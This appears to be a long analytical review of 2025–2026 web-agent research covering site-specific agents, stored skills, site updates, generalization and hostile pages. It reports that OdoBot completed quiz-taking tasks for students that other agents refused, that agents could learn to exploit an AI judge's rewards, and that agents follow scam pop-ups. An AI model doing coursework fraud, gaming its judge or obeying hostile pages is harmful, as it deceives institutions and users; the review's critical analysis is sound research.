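Suppose a university wants an agent only to operate its course-management software and doesn't care whether it can also book a flight. The university wants routine tasks done quickly, cheaply and the same way each time. Its staff know when the software will change, so they can retest the agent before each update, which they couldn't do with someone else's website.

*Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (Ianta and Stroulia, 2026) presents OdoBot, an agent of this kind for Canvas, a popular learning platform. OdoBot starts from 45 recordings, each of a person completing one task. It merges them into a graph that links each event, such as a click on a certain button or a request to the server, to the one that came next. For a new task, OdoBot picks the most similar recording, plans a path through the graph and follows it.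 It tracks its progress by comparing the browser's address and network traffic with the recordings. During the run, it needs the language model mainly for details that vary, such as which course to open or what text to type.

OdoBot was compared with two general agents on 45 new tasks, and all three used GPT-5.5. In this table, "WebVoyager" means the agent published with the benchmark of the same name.

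| Agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| OdoBot | 76.4% | 19,900 |
| Agent-E, which reads text | 85.3% | 35,200 |
| WebVoyager, with 1920 by 1080 screenshots | 72.9% | 101,500 |

OdoBot used far fewer tokens than Agent-E but completed fewer tasks. Per successful task, OdoBot used about 26,000 tokens and Agent-E about 41,000. Building the graph took 10.3 million tokens, and the researchers calculate that OdoBot has to run 676 tasks to make up for this compared with Agent-E, or 120 compared with WebVoyager. These figures leave out the time people spent recording the tasks, and the break-even count starts again from zero if an update forces a complete rebuild.

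Site knowledge helped most where Canvas is confusing. For example, the options for joining a group are on the course page that lists the groups, not in the group settings. Both general agents sometimes got lost looking for them, while OdoBot's recordings included the route.

Each test task was a variation on one of the recorded tasks, with a different course and names, and Canvas itself stayed the same. The 76.4% therefore measures how well the agent repeats familiar tasks on a familiar site. This is the right figure for the university, but it may no longer apply after the next Canvas update.

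### Workflows, programs and tools

SteP's developers wrote their site knowledge by hand. Newer systems have a language model write it, and they store it outside the model's weights, where people can read, edit or delete it. The four that SkillShift-Bench tests work like this:

| System | What it stores | Where the knowledge comes from | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) | written workflows, with blanks such as `{product_name}` | tasks the agent completed | as advice in its prompt |
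| ASI (agent skill induction) | short Python programs | tasks the agent completed | as extra actions |
| SkillWeaver | functions for Playwright, a browser-control library | the agent's own practice on the site | as extra actions |
| WALT | tools for the site's own functions, such as search and sorting | exploration of the site in advance | as extra actions |

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how ASI makes a program. On a shop's management site, the agent clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", searched for "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2. A language model then turned the two clicks into `open_marketing_reviews()` and the search into `search_reviews(...)`. ASI replayed the task with the new functions but left out the final answer, so the agent could not pass by repeating it. ASI keeps a function only if an AI judge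 accepts the new run, the run uses the function, and every call changes the page. On WebArena's shopping site, about 16% of attempts passed.

These two functions depend on the site to different degrees. `open_marketing_reviews()` hard-codes the names of both links, so it will fail if someone renames a menu. The search function takes the numbers of the search box and button as inputs, so the agent has to find them on the current page each time.

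WALT includes more protection against site changes. One agent demonstrates a function of the site, a second turns the demonstration into a script and tries to replace clicks with a direct URL, and a third tests the result. The scripts store backup selectors, and if a script fails anyway, a fresh agent takes over. Prabhu and colleagues admit that selectors can drift after a major redesign. They also haven't tested WALT on enterprise software, where the case for specialization is strongest.

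### What does stored knowledge add?

Wang and colleagues' agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), completed 32.7% of WebArena's tasks without stored skills, 36.3% with AWM and 40.4% with ASI. AWM and ASI both learn during the test, so the agent starts later tasks with knowledge from earlier tasks on the same site, often ones made from the same template.

Stored skills can save an agent a lot of time. On a task to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the agent without stored skills used up its 50 steps before finishing. The agent with AWM needed 27 steps, and the agent with ASI needed only 4.

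WALT scored 50.1% on WebArena and 52.9% on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks depend on images. That puts it about 10 points above ASI on WebArena, but WALT ran on GPT-5, a much newer model. A better measure of what the tools add comes from switching them on and off, as Prabhu and colleagues did on VisualWebArena's classifieds site:

| Model | Success without tools | Success with tools | Average steps |
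|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 7.6 → 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% | 10.5 → 8.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5% | 61.5% | 8.9 → 6.5 |

The site has 234 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. None of the three gains is convincing alone, though all are in the same direction. The full system, which also has a better page reader and an outside check on whether the task is finished, reached 64.1%. Its largest gain over a tool-free control on any VisualWebArena site was a relative 31%. The reduction in steps, between 13% and 27%, was more consistent.

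Some stored knowledge is useful on other websites. Wang and colleagues took skills from WebArena's imitation sites to three real ones, with ten tasks on each. ASI raised the success rate from 80% to 90% at the retailer Target, from 40% to 77% on Reddit and from 63% to 93% on Google Maps. Some skills did not fit the new sites. For example, one function sorted products through a drop-down menu, but Target opens a sidebar. The agent often noticed such mismatches and rarely tried to use the functions. Ten tasks per site is very few, but the agent's behavior suggests that a capable model can ignore stored knowledge that no longer applies.

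### Why recorded tests break

Software testers have found that recorded knowledge of a site can stop working when the site changes. They record a series of clicks and entries, then replay it after each change to check that a web application still works. Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016), in *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, examined 453 versions of eight applications and found 1,065 cases in which a test had broken. Obsolete selectors accounted for 73.6% of them.

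A selector such as `/html/body/div[2]/span` points to a `span` element inside the second `div` block on the page. If a developer adds a banner above that block, the selector may find the wrong element or nothing at all. A test that uses the selector can then fail even though the site still works. ROBULA+, an algorithm from 2016, tries to generate selectors that are more likely to survive such changes. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have evaluated ROBULA+ only with Selenium, one of several testing frameworks.

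Santos de Moura and colleagues studied two other frameworks, Cypress and Playwright. They examined 580 cases from four open-source projects in which a developer had replaced a selector. For each case, the researchers restored the old selector and reran the test. The test failed in 449 cases (77%), and the old selector still worked in the other 131. The failure rate ranged from 55% in one project to 96% in another. These figures cover only selectors that developers chose to replace, so the share of all selectors that an update breaks must be lower.

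Tests on live websites can break quickly. *Who's to Blame?* (2025) describes running tests derived from Mind2Web on the current versions of the websites. After repair, 81.7% of the broken tests broke again within six months.

Breakage rates from test scripts probably overstate how often an update will make an agent fail, because a script carries out its steps whatever is on the page, while an agent can decide not to use a stored skill. The overstatement is smaller for agents that follow their recordings closely. OdoBot, for example, depends heavily on selectors like the one above, and in one Canvas task it could not find a recorded element even though nobody had updated the software.

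### Old skills on a new version

SkillShift-Bench has 355 tasks on three systems that Chen and colleagues hosted themselves. For the GitLab tasks, agents learn skills on version 12.0, from 2019, then use them on version 16.0, from 2023. The shop software Magento goes from version 1.9 to 2.4, which has a reorganised management interface. For WordPress, the theme changes but the software doesn't, so this is a redesign rather than an update.

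The researchers kept the tasks and the relevant data the same across versions and checked by hand that every task was possible in every condition. They also added two kinds of disturbance to both versions. One changes the page's styling and the attributes that selectors rely on. The other blocks the page with a window until the agent closes it.

These are the success rates in percent, averaged over GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2:

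| | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50.07 | 53.65 | 35.13 | 46.82 |
| Old version, altered pages | 43.35 | 48.80 | 28.75 | 43.53 |
| Old version, blocking window | 22.45 | 24.43 | 15.63 | 25.46 |
| New version | 41.28 | 41.84 | 17.80 | 41.17 |
| New version, altered pages | 37.65 | 33.19 | 13.85 | 32.74 |
| New version, blocking window | 16.90 | 15.79 | 9.71 | 19.09 |

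All four systems did worse on the new version. ASI's score fell by 12 points, from 53.65% to 41.84%, and WALT's by only 6. SkillWeaver lost 17 points, about half its score.

ASI's lowest score, 15.79%, has little to do with the update. A blocking window cut its success rate by 29 points on the old version, where every skill was up to date. The same window cut AWM's by 28 points, although AWM's skills are only written advice.

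### Are outdated skills to blame?

Chen and colleagues don't report results for the same agents without stored skills. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the skills went out of date or the new version was simply harder for these models. If S is the success rate with skills and B the rate without, the part of the fall that comes from the skills is

(S_old − S_new) − (B_old − B_new)

ASI scored 11.8 points lower on the new version of the website than on the old one. If an agent without skills fell 8 points, from 48% to 40% (invented figures), the skills would account for the remaining 3.8 points of ASI's drop.

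Judging by the agents' logs, outdated skills probably explain only a small share of the fall in success rate for ASI and WALT, whose agents rarely used their skills. ASI's agents called a stored skill 0.18 times per task on the old version and 0.10 times on the new one, where about 14% of calls failed, or roughly 1.4 per 100 tasks. Even if each of the 8 missing calls per 100 tasks would have turned a failed task into a success, and each failed call did the reverse, outdated skills would explain about 9 of the 12 points ASI lost. The true figure is probably much lower, because agents complete many tasks without calling a skill. WALT's agents made only about 2 failed calls per 100 tasks on the new version, while their success rate fell by 6 points.

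Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used callable skills, making 0.07 calls per task on the old version and 0.05 on the new one. Its average success rate still fell from 45% to 32%. That average includes results from AWM, whose workflows can influence an agent without being called.

Some of Chen and colleagues' additional experiments on Magento also suggest that outdated skills were not the main problem. Using workflows from the old version, AWM's success rate rose from 32% on the old version to 49% on the new one, though the new interface may just have been easier for it. In another experiment, ASI learned new skills on the new version, which should have helped if outdated skills were the main problem. With altered pages, it scored 35.1% with the new skills and 36.8% with the old ones. With a blocking window, the scores were 14.9% and 16.7%. There is no such comparison for the new version without either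 disturbance, which would have been the most useful.

Outdated skills could have done more harm in SkillWeaver, which had the largest fall and whose agents called skills more than once per task on average. Only about 2% of its skill calls on the new version counted as failures, but this figure might miss skills that ran without an error and led the agent to the wrong page.

In SkillShift-Bench, WALT's agents made only about 9 tool calls per 100 tasks, which is odd because on VisualWebArena's classifieds site the agent called the search tool alone 262 times in 234 tasks. The tools may have suited the SkillShift-Bench tasks badly, or the smaller models may have tended not to use them. Either way, the benchmark provides little evidence of how an update affects an agent that relies on its tools all the time, as a company's specialised agent would.

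In one failure, ASI's agent does seem to have used old information. The task was to add up the last five completed orders in Magento. On the old version, the agent opened the list of orders and gave the right total after five steps. On the new version, it gave a wrong total in its first action, without opening the list. Chen and colleagues call this total stale but don't say where it came from.

### Checking what is possible now

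Chen and colleagues also tried to make old skills more useful without relearning them. At each step, their method has the model propose two actions, which can be stored skills or ordinary clicks. A program checks whether each action's target is on the page, visible, enabled and not covered by something else. The model then receives the results and chooses one of the two actions.

With GPT-5 mini and the same ASI skills, this raised the average success rate over the six conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%. The gain was largest on the old version with a blocking window, from 26.7% to 33.2%. Without disturbances, the success rate rose by nearly 4 points on the old version but only from 42.8% to 43.3% on the new one, so the method seems to improve the agent's choices in general more than it repairs the effects of an update.

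Much of the improvement may come from asking the model to compare two proposals. On Magento, taking the model's first proposal gave a success rate of 32.7%. Adding the comparison raised this to 37.0%, and adding the checks raised it to 39.2%.

SkillShift-Bench used three models from 2025, and the newest model in any of these experiments is OdoBot's GPT-5.5. None of the experiments tests the strongest agents of late 2026, which may need stored skills less or be better at noticing when those skills are out of date. A fine-tuned agent could be harder to repair after a site update, because its owner can't delete an outdated menu name from the model's weights.

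### What should a developer disclose?

A specialised agent's score is useful to a buyer who knows what the score covers. "76% success on Canvas" could describe a general agent or one that had seen every kind of task beforehand. A fuller description of OdoBot's result would be "76% on 45 kinds of task, after one human demonstration of each, on the same Canvas installation". Developers should also give the software's version number and say whether the agent kept learning during the test.

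Developers should report the same model's score without the site knowledge alongside the headline figure. They can get this score by running the agent with its stored skills removed, as Wang and colleagues did, or by testing the base model if the agent is fine-tuned. If the agent uses stored skills, developers should also report how often it calls them, since a library it rarely uses can't explain a high score.

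Buyers also need to know how well the agent works after an update. A developer who has tested it on a later version should publish that score, and one who hasn't should say so. The effort of relearning also matters, because a system that needs 676 tasks to break even is a poor choice for software that changes every few hundred tasks.

Specialization can also affect an agent's safeguards. Agent-E and WebVoyager refused some of the Canvas tasks that involved taking a quiz for a student, but OdoBot never refused, although all three used GPT-5.5. OdoBot could not complete most of the quizzes, but it completed one quiz in four of its five runs. Ianta and Stroulia suggest that agents may need new safeguards if the language model makes fewer of the decisions. A company that buys such an agent should know which of the model's usual refusals still work.

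## How well do trained agents do on websites they have never seen?

Most people who use a web agent will want it to work on websites it was never trained on. Researchers test this with held-out websites, which supplied no fine-tuning data. In three studies from 2026, training small open models on one set of websites raised their success rates on others by 6 to 17 points, so training can teach skills that carry over. None of the three studies measured how much the agents had memorized about the sites they were trained on.

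Tests on unseen websites are less common than they should be. *Weasel* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies that trained agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and tested them on other tasks in the same environment.

### Mind2Web's three test sets

The idea of testing on new websites isn't new. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, trained models on 1,009 tasks from 73 websites and made three test sets:

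- 252 new tasks on familiar websites
- 177 tasks on new websites in familiar domains, such as travel or shopping
- 912 tasks from two domains, Information and Service, that they had left out of training entirely

They scored each step separately. A step counted as correct if the model chose both the right element and the right action, and the model always received the correct history, so one mistake didn't spoil the steps after it. These are the average scores:

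| Model | New tasks, familiar websites | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned, 50 tasks per set | 47.9% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted, same 50 tasks per set | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

The fine-tuned model scored 13 points lower on new websites than on familiar ones. GPT-3.5 dropped only 1 point, but its score was already too low to fall much. GPT-4, a better comparison, dropped 6 points on new websites, while the fine-tuned model dropped 15 on the same tasks. This suggests that the new sites were somewhat harder in general and that training on the old ones accounts for part of the gap. On new domains the drops were closer, at 10 points for GPT-4 and 13 for the fine-tuned model. With 50 tasks per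 set, differences of this size could be due to chance.

GPT-4 also had some help from fine-tuning. Mind2Web pages have over a thousand elements on average, so a small model trained on the dataset first made a shortlist, and GPT-4 chose from that. The small model was slightly better on familiar sites, where its top 50 choices included the right element 88.9% of the time, compared with about 85% on other sites.

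The second row of the table allows a better calculation, because it shows the same model before training. (Deng and colleagues label that row as element selection, which ignores whether the action was right, so the true step scores may be a little lower.) Fine-tuning raised the score by 41 points on familiar websites and by 31 points on new ones:

(52.0 − 10.8) − (38.9 − 7.8) = 10.1

About three-quarters of the improvement carried over to websites the model had never seen. Much of that may have come from learning basic skills, since the model's earlier tuning had covered multiple-choice questions but not web code. The remaining 10 points depended on some feature of the familiar test set.

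The 10 points may reflect knowledge of the tasks as well as the websites. According to *AdaptAgent* (2024), the tasks in the familiar-website test overlap substantially with the training tasks, which could inflate the score. The paper compares the wording of all the tasks on each site and builds a new test set from the least similar ones.

Deng and colleagues instead concluded from the table that the main difficulty was the variety of website designs, not the subject matter, because new domains were no harder than new websites.

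### One task on each of 1,167 websites

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test for agents that work from screenshots. They pooled ten existing sets of tasks and had GPT-4o create easier tasks from parts of the harder ones. They then set aside 1,167 test tasks, each on a different live website, and deleted every other task on those websites from the training set, which left 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites.

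Bai and colleagues decided against training on nine of the sets and testing on the tenth, which would have been simpler, because benchmarks share websites, domains and types of task. Online-Mind2Web, for example, takes most of its tasks from Mind2Web, so holding it out would still leave its websites in the training data. WebGym's pool includes Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, so a high Online-Mind2Web score from an agent trained on that pool would be hard to interpret.

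The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. They had it attempt tasks on live sites and trained it only on the attempts that succeeded. Its success rate on the new websites rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. With 1,167 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the gain is far larger than chance would produce.

There are two reasons to think 42.9% is somewhat too high. First, it is the agent's highest score on the test set at any point during training, and picking the highest score favours lucky results. Second, GPT-4o judged both the test runs and the training attempts, so the agent could partly learn what GPT-4o accepts, which would raise its score on any website. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 80 runs and found that a list of criteria for each task made it stricter and more accurate, but a strict judge can still make mistakes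 that an agent learns to exploit.

The test websites were new to this round of training but may not have been new to Qwen3-VL, whose earlier training included data from web environments. Any earlier exposure can't easily explain the gain, because the agent already had it before this round.

GPT-4o scored 27.1% on the test and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks. Neither could give accurate coordinates, so they chose from numbered marks instead. Both are much older than the best agents of late 2026, so their scores are of little use for judging today's agents.

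#### Twenty websites supply half the tasks

WebGym's training set covers 127,645 websites, but about half of the tasks come from only 20 of them, mostly because one of the ten task sources has 128,499 synthetic tasks on 13 websites. Bai and colleagues kept this imbalance to give the agent enough repetition on some sites.

The best agent drew its tasks uniformly from the whole pool. One of the experiments ran for 36,000 attempts. In that many, an agent sampling this way would make about 18,000 attempts on the 20 most common websites, or about 900 on each. With the other 18,000, it could visit at most one in seven of the remaining websites.

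Nine hundred attempts on one site give the agent plenty of opportunity to memorize it. The test can't show whether the agent did, because it includes none of those 20 sites.

### Practising on copies

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* presents VeriEnv, a system that trains agents on copies of real websites. For each site, a coding agent running on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots and writes a working copy with its own database. It then clicks through the copy and fixes what doesn't work. On average, a copy took 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60.

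Because the developers control the database, a short program can check whether a task is complete without an AI judge. One task, on a copy of an apartment-rental site, is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio by price and report the first one. The program runs the same query and compares its result with the agent's answer. However, human reviewers found that 90% of the tasks they sampled were possible and 76% of the checks were correct.

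Two small models practised on 97 copies, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own successful attempts. They compared this with fine-tuning on data from Agent Data Protocol, a project that converts many existing agent datasets to one format. The table shows success rates:

| Model | Training data | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 7.9% | 13.2% |
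| | Agent Data Protocol | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| | VeriEnv | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| | Agent Data Protocol | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| | VeriEnv | 12.7% | 24.5% |

VeriEnv improved both models' scores on both benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks, so Qwen's gain there is 10 tasks, or 1.8 standard errors, and Llama's is 16 tasks, or 3.3 standard errors. The final scores are still low, and an agent that fails six out of seven tasks has little practical use.

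The researchers say they excluded from training any site that overlapped with the benchmarks' test sets. This is easy to believe for WebArena-Lite, because its sites are self-hosted imitations, while the training sites are copies of commercial sites like CarMax and Eventbrite. It is less clear for Online-Mind2Web. The researchers chose training sites with the help of the Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web site lists, and they mention only technical failures, such as missing start-up scripts, when explaining how 136 candidates became 97. They call only the WebArena test "fully out-of-domain". The WebArena-Lite results are therefore the safer evidence of skill on new websites.

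### Did overlapping data help Llama?

Agent Data Protocol training raised Llama's score on Online-Mind2Web from 11.4% to 24.1%. VeriEnv attributes the gain to overlap between the benchmark and the training data, which include Mind2Web and related datasets. If this explanation is right, this is a rare case of a measurable benefit from having seen the test's websites or tasks before.

Training on Agent Data Protocol improved Llama's score by 12.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and 6.1 on WebArena-Lite. Overlap between the training data and Online-Mind2Web could account for the extra 6.7 points, but these results don't establish that it does. Llama's gain from VeriEnv training was also larger on Online-Mind2Web than on WebArena-Lite, by 3.5 points, and VeriEnv's developers say they removed the overlap. Subtracting that 3.5 from the 6.7 leaves about 3 points that might be specific to Agent Data Protocol,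 with a standard error of about 5.

Qwen's result is a bigger problem for the explanation. Qwen was trained on the same data, with the same overlap, but its Online-Mind2Web score fell by 1.8 points. Although that drop is only four tasks and could be chance, there is no sign of Llama's large gain.

Overlap can't explain a lower score. The researchers think the mixture of datasets made it harder for Qwen to reason coherently and to write its actions in the expected format. Synatra, another dataset in their comparison, consists of demonstrations generated from tutorials. It also lowered Qwen's score on WebArena-Lite while raising Llama's, so other people's training data may simply tend to disrupt Qwen.

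If so, Qwen may have memorized as much about the websites as Llama did but been unable to use it, because an agent that writes an invalid action fails regardless of what it remembers. Or neither model may have memorized much, and Llama, which could complete only 3% of WebArena-Lite's tasks at the start, may have mostly learned how to operate a browser. The researchers could check by splitting the 220 tasks according to whether their websites appear in the Agent Data Protocol data. If familiarity with the websites helped, the benefit should show up mainly on tasks whose websites appear there.

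### Larger models and invented websites

The largest trained model tested on unseen websites is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in *OpAgent*. *OpAgent* trained it with reinforcement learning on live websites, then tested it on 87 others. An AI judge scored each run out of 5 for task completion, and the average rose from 2.01 to 3.56. A version that skipped the initial supervised training reached 3.09.

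These averages leave out runs that the judge marked as invalid, for example because the site demanded a login. There were 12 such runs before training and 10 after, so the two averages cover slightly different sites. Giving every excluded run a score of 1 would reduce the gain only from 1.55 points to 1.40. A more serious weakness, which WebGym shares, is that the judge also supplied rewards during training.

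OpAgent's developers trained a different model on WebArena's test sites, so their two experiments don't show how the same agent does on familiar and unfamiliar websites.

Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, used two kinds of practice site. Some were recordings of real websites' network traffic, which software can replay so that the site behaves the same way each time. The others were inventions. Claude Code, a coding agent, built each one around a skill such as choosing a date, with a random subject (a yoga studio, say) and a random visual style. Without the random subjects and styles, the sites came out looking alike. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model improved on all four tests:

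| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 new invented websites | 56.9% | 70.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop, online shopping | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench, less common tasks | 21.8% | 33.5% |

The first test uses new websites, but the same coding agent built them and the practice sites from the same recipe. Kar and colleagues call it a test of in-distribution generalization. The live benchmarks are a harder test of whether the skills carry over.

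Kar and colleagues decided which skills the invented sites should teach by having a model attempt Online-Mind2Web's tasks and looking at what the tasks required. This could have given the agent an advantage on that benchmark, but there is little sign that it did, because the gain there (10.6 points) was about the same as on the other two live benchmarks.

Training on websites can even help agents outside the browser. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that training on generated websites improved an agent in most categories of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Site-specific memorization is unlikely to explain this improvement, because a spreadsheet program doesn't share a training website's addresses or menus.

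### Do more websites help?

If variety discourages memorization, agents trained on more websites should do better on new ones. Bai and colleagues tested a version of this by removing a random half of WebGym's 24 subject areas and keeping the rest of the training recipe the same.

| WebGym training | Success on new websites |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| Half the subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
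| All subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% |
| All subject areas, easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| All subject areas, tasks drawn uniformly | 38.2% |
| The same, with lower limits on the number of steps | 42.9% |

The agent trained on all the subject areas scored 3.5 points higher than the one trained on half of them. This comparison is fairer than the one in TimeWarp, where the agents trained on more designs also had more data, because here a larger pool of tasks did not mean more training. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. According to the supplement to *WebGym*, two runs with all the subject areas differed by less than a point, but there was only one run with half of them.

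Bai and colleagues argue that repetition can't explain the difference, because 36,000 attempts is far fewer than the 150,000 or so tasks that were left. That holds for the pool as a whole but not for the hard tasks, which made up three in ten of the attempts but, by the paper's ratio, only about one in 31 of the tasks. So the agent with half the subjects attempted each hard task about twice on average, and the agent with all the subjects about once. Bai and colleagues themselves suspect that repeating hard tasks caused overfitting, since the score of the agent with all the subjects began to fall late in training. Practising only on easy tasks, which cover many more websites, gave a better score and no such decline.

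The experiment varies both websites and subjects. An agent that never practised on travel sites may do badly on a new one because it doesn't know how people book flights, rather than because it memorized other sites. To isolate the effect of the number of websites, an experiment could keep the same subjects and number of tasks, and change only how many sites the tasks come from.

VeriEnv reports that scores on both of its benchmarks generally rose as more copied websites were added to training. But each site came with about 50 tasks, so the agents that trained on more websites also trained on more tasks.

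More training data doesn't always help. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues trained models on AgentTrek, a set of recorded web tasks, and tested them on other benchmarks. Training Qwen3-8B on all 52,000 recorded steps raised its score on WebArena-Lite from 16.4% to 17.7%, but slightly lowered its scores on MiniWoB++ and on WorkArena's simpler tasks.

Their remedy is to keep fewer, more varied steps from each recording. The method starts with the best pair of steps and then repeatedly adds the step k with the highest value of

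Φ(k) + Σ D(k, i)

Training steps can be selected by how closely the page matches the task's goal and how much the step differs from each one already chosen. Trained on 10,000 steps selected this way, Qwen3-8B scored 21.2% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 16.5% when trained on 10,000 random steps. Two other small models also scored higher with selected steps, by 3 and 5 points. On the full WebArena, which has about five times as many tasks, the advantage was only 1 to 2 points for all three models.

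Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues say that variety reduces overfitting to particular websites. Their results are consistent with that idea but don't test it. The method chooses among steps within each recording, so it adds no websites, and the gain could come from dropping steps that were mistakes or had little to do with the task.

### The missing half of the comparison

Suppose two agents both improve from 26% to 43% on new websites. On new tasks at the sites where they trained, one also rises from 26% to 43%, while the other reaches 70%. A test on new websites can't tell these agents apart, although the second has learned a great deal that works only on its training sites. (All the figures for familiar sites are invented.)

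The 2026 studies lack the first half of the Mind2Web calculation, the gain on familiar websites. WebGym could have measured this gain with a few hundred new tasks on its 20 most common sites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* reports results on both familiar and unfamiliar sites for one trained agent, but it uses a different benchmark for each, so the tasks differ as well as the websites.

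*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* includes a separate experiment on mastering a single site. The researchers copied several of WebArena's websites and trained a specialist agent on each copy over several rounds. The agents kept improving on their own sites, most of all on the shop and its management pages. They also improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that writes tasks without access to a site's database and relies on an AI judge.

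The researchers report each specialist's results only on its own WebArena site. Testing it on the other sites after every round would have helped to separate general skill from facts about the site. If its score rose on all of them, it was learning to use websites, whereas a rise only on its own site would probably come from knowledge of that site or that kind of site.

An agent that kept clicking where a button used to be would do worse on unfamiliar sites than its base model, as Qwen-3 4B did on some of TimeWarp's unseen redesigns. The agents from WebGym, VeriEnv and Weblica did better than their base models on new sites, so whatever they memorized, the skills they gained outweighed any bad habits there.

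Most of the trained models in these 2026 studies have 3 to 9 billion parameters, though OpAgent's developers also trained models with 32 and 72 billion. Outsiders can't easily run even the simpler test on the strongest agents of late 2026, because they would need to know which websites a company used for training to choose others.

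## Do hostile or faulty pages expose the same weakness?

Web agents often fail when a page is broken or deceptive. Site-specific memorization could be one reason, but prompted general models with no training on the site fail too. Existing studies therefore show that agents are fragile on such pages, but not that memorization is the cause.

### What would memory do on a hostile page?

Suppose an agent learned a shop's checkout from recordings in which the gift-wrap box was always empty. It never had a reason to look at the box, so if the shop starts ticking it in advance, the agent may pay for gift wrap. If an unexpected window opens, the agent may click where the "Continue" button was in the recordings and hit something in the window instead. If a page imitates a familiar login form, the agent may type the password without checking the address.

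Ignoring the current page could also protect an agent. An advertisement can't mislead an agent that never reads it, and an agent that remembers a bank's real address can recognise an imitation. The hypothesis therefore makes a clear prediction only for traps that work because the agent overlooks something.

To test it, researchers could show the same hostile pages to one model before and after site-specific training. They would need traps on the training websites and matching traps on websites the agent had never seen. If D is the share of traps the agent falls for, the effect of site memory is

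(D_after − D_before on training sites) − (D_after − D_before on other sites)

As in the Mind2Web calculation, the second bracket removes the general effects of training, which here might include a greater readiness to press buttons.

The researchers would also have to account for how capable each agent is, because a weak agent may never reach the trap. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that agents with a success rate of 30.8% on clean pages seemed the least susceptible to manipulation. Browser Use, which completed 76.3% of the clean tasks, was among the most susceptible. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pair every attack with a harmless version of the same task, and count a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent can complete the harmless version.

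### When a working site breaks

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tests whether web agents reload a faulty page, as a person usually would. It places a program between the agent and the website to intercept network traffic, and this program can replace a normal page with a faulty one. The study tested a different agent on each of three benchmarks, including REAL, a set of copies of popular websites. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates below are dated.

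| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent averaged 3 steps after a network error, compared with 13 normally, because it tended to declare the task impossible. An agent following a remembered route would be more likely to keep clicking. On WebVoyager, telling the agent to reload the page brought its score almost back to normal, so it could do the tasks but didn't respond sensibly to the error on its own.

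The WebArena agent was SteP, whose developers had written site-specific instructions for it. It lost 70% of its successes to network errors, about the same as the 73% lost by REAL's basic demonstration agent and less than the 95% lost on WebVoyager. These figures show no sign that site knowledge made an agent more fragile. The comparison is weak, though, because the benchmarks differ and SteP's knowledge was in its prompts, not its weights.

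Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up to REAL that promised free cryptocurrency and sent anyone who accepted to an unrelated website. GPT-4o accepted in 97% of tasks, and the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B accepted in 98% and 87%. In some runs the agent then kept working on the wrong website, and in one it searched there for a laptop. The researchers had not fine-tuned these general models on REAL, though an agent following a memorized procedure might behave the same way. The agents usually coped with harmless pop-ups that had a close button.

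### When a click stops working

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks, then changed how the pages looked or behaved. They tested eight general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores are the average share of checkpoints passed, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished task.

| Change to the website | Checkpoints passed |
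|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Decoys and broken-up text in the page's code | 50% |
| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 46% |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% |

People passed every checkpoint in all seven versions. When actions failed at random, they needed 10.3 steps instead of 7.0, close to the 10.8 they would need if they repeated each failed action until it worked (7.0 / 0.65).

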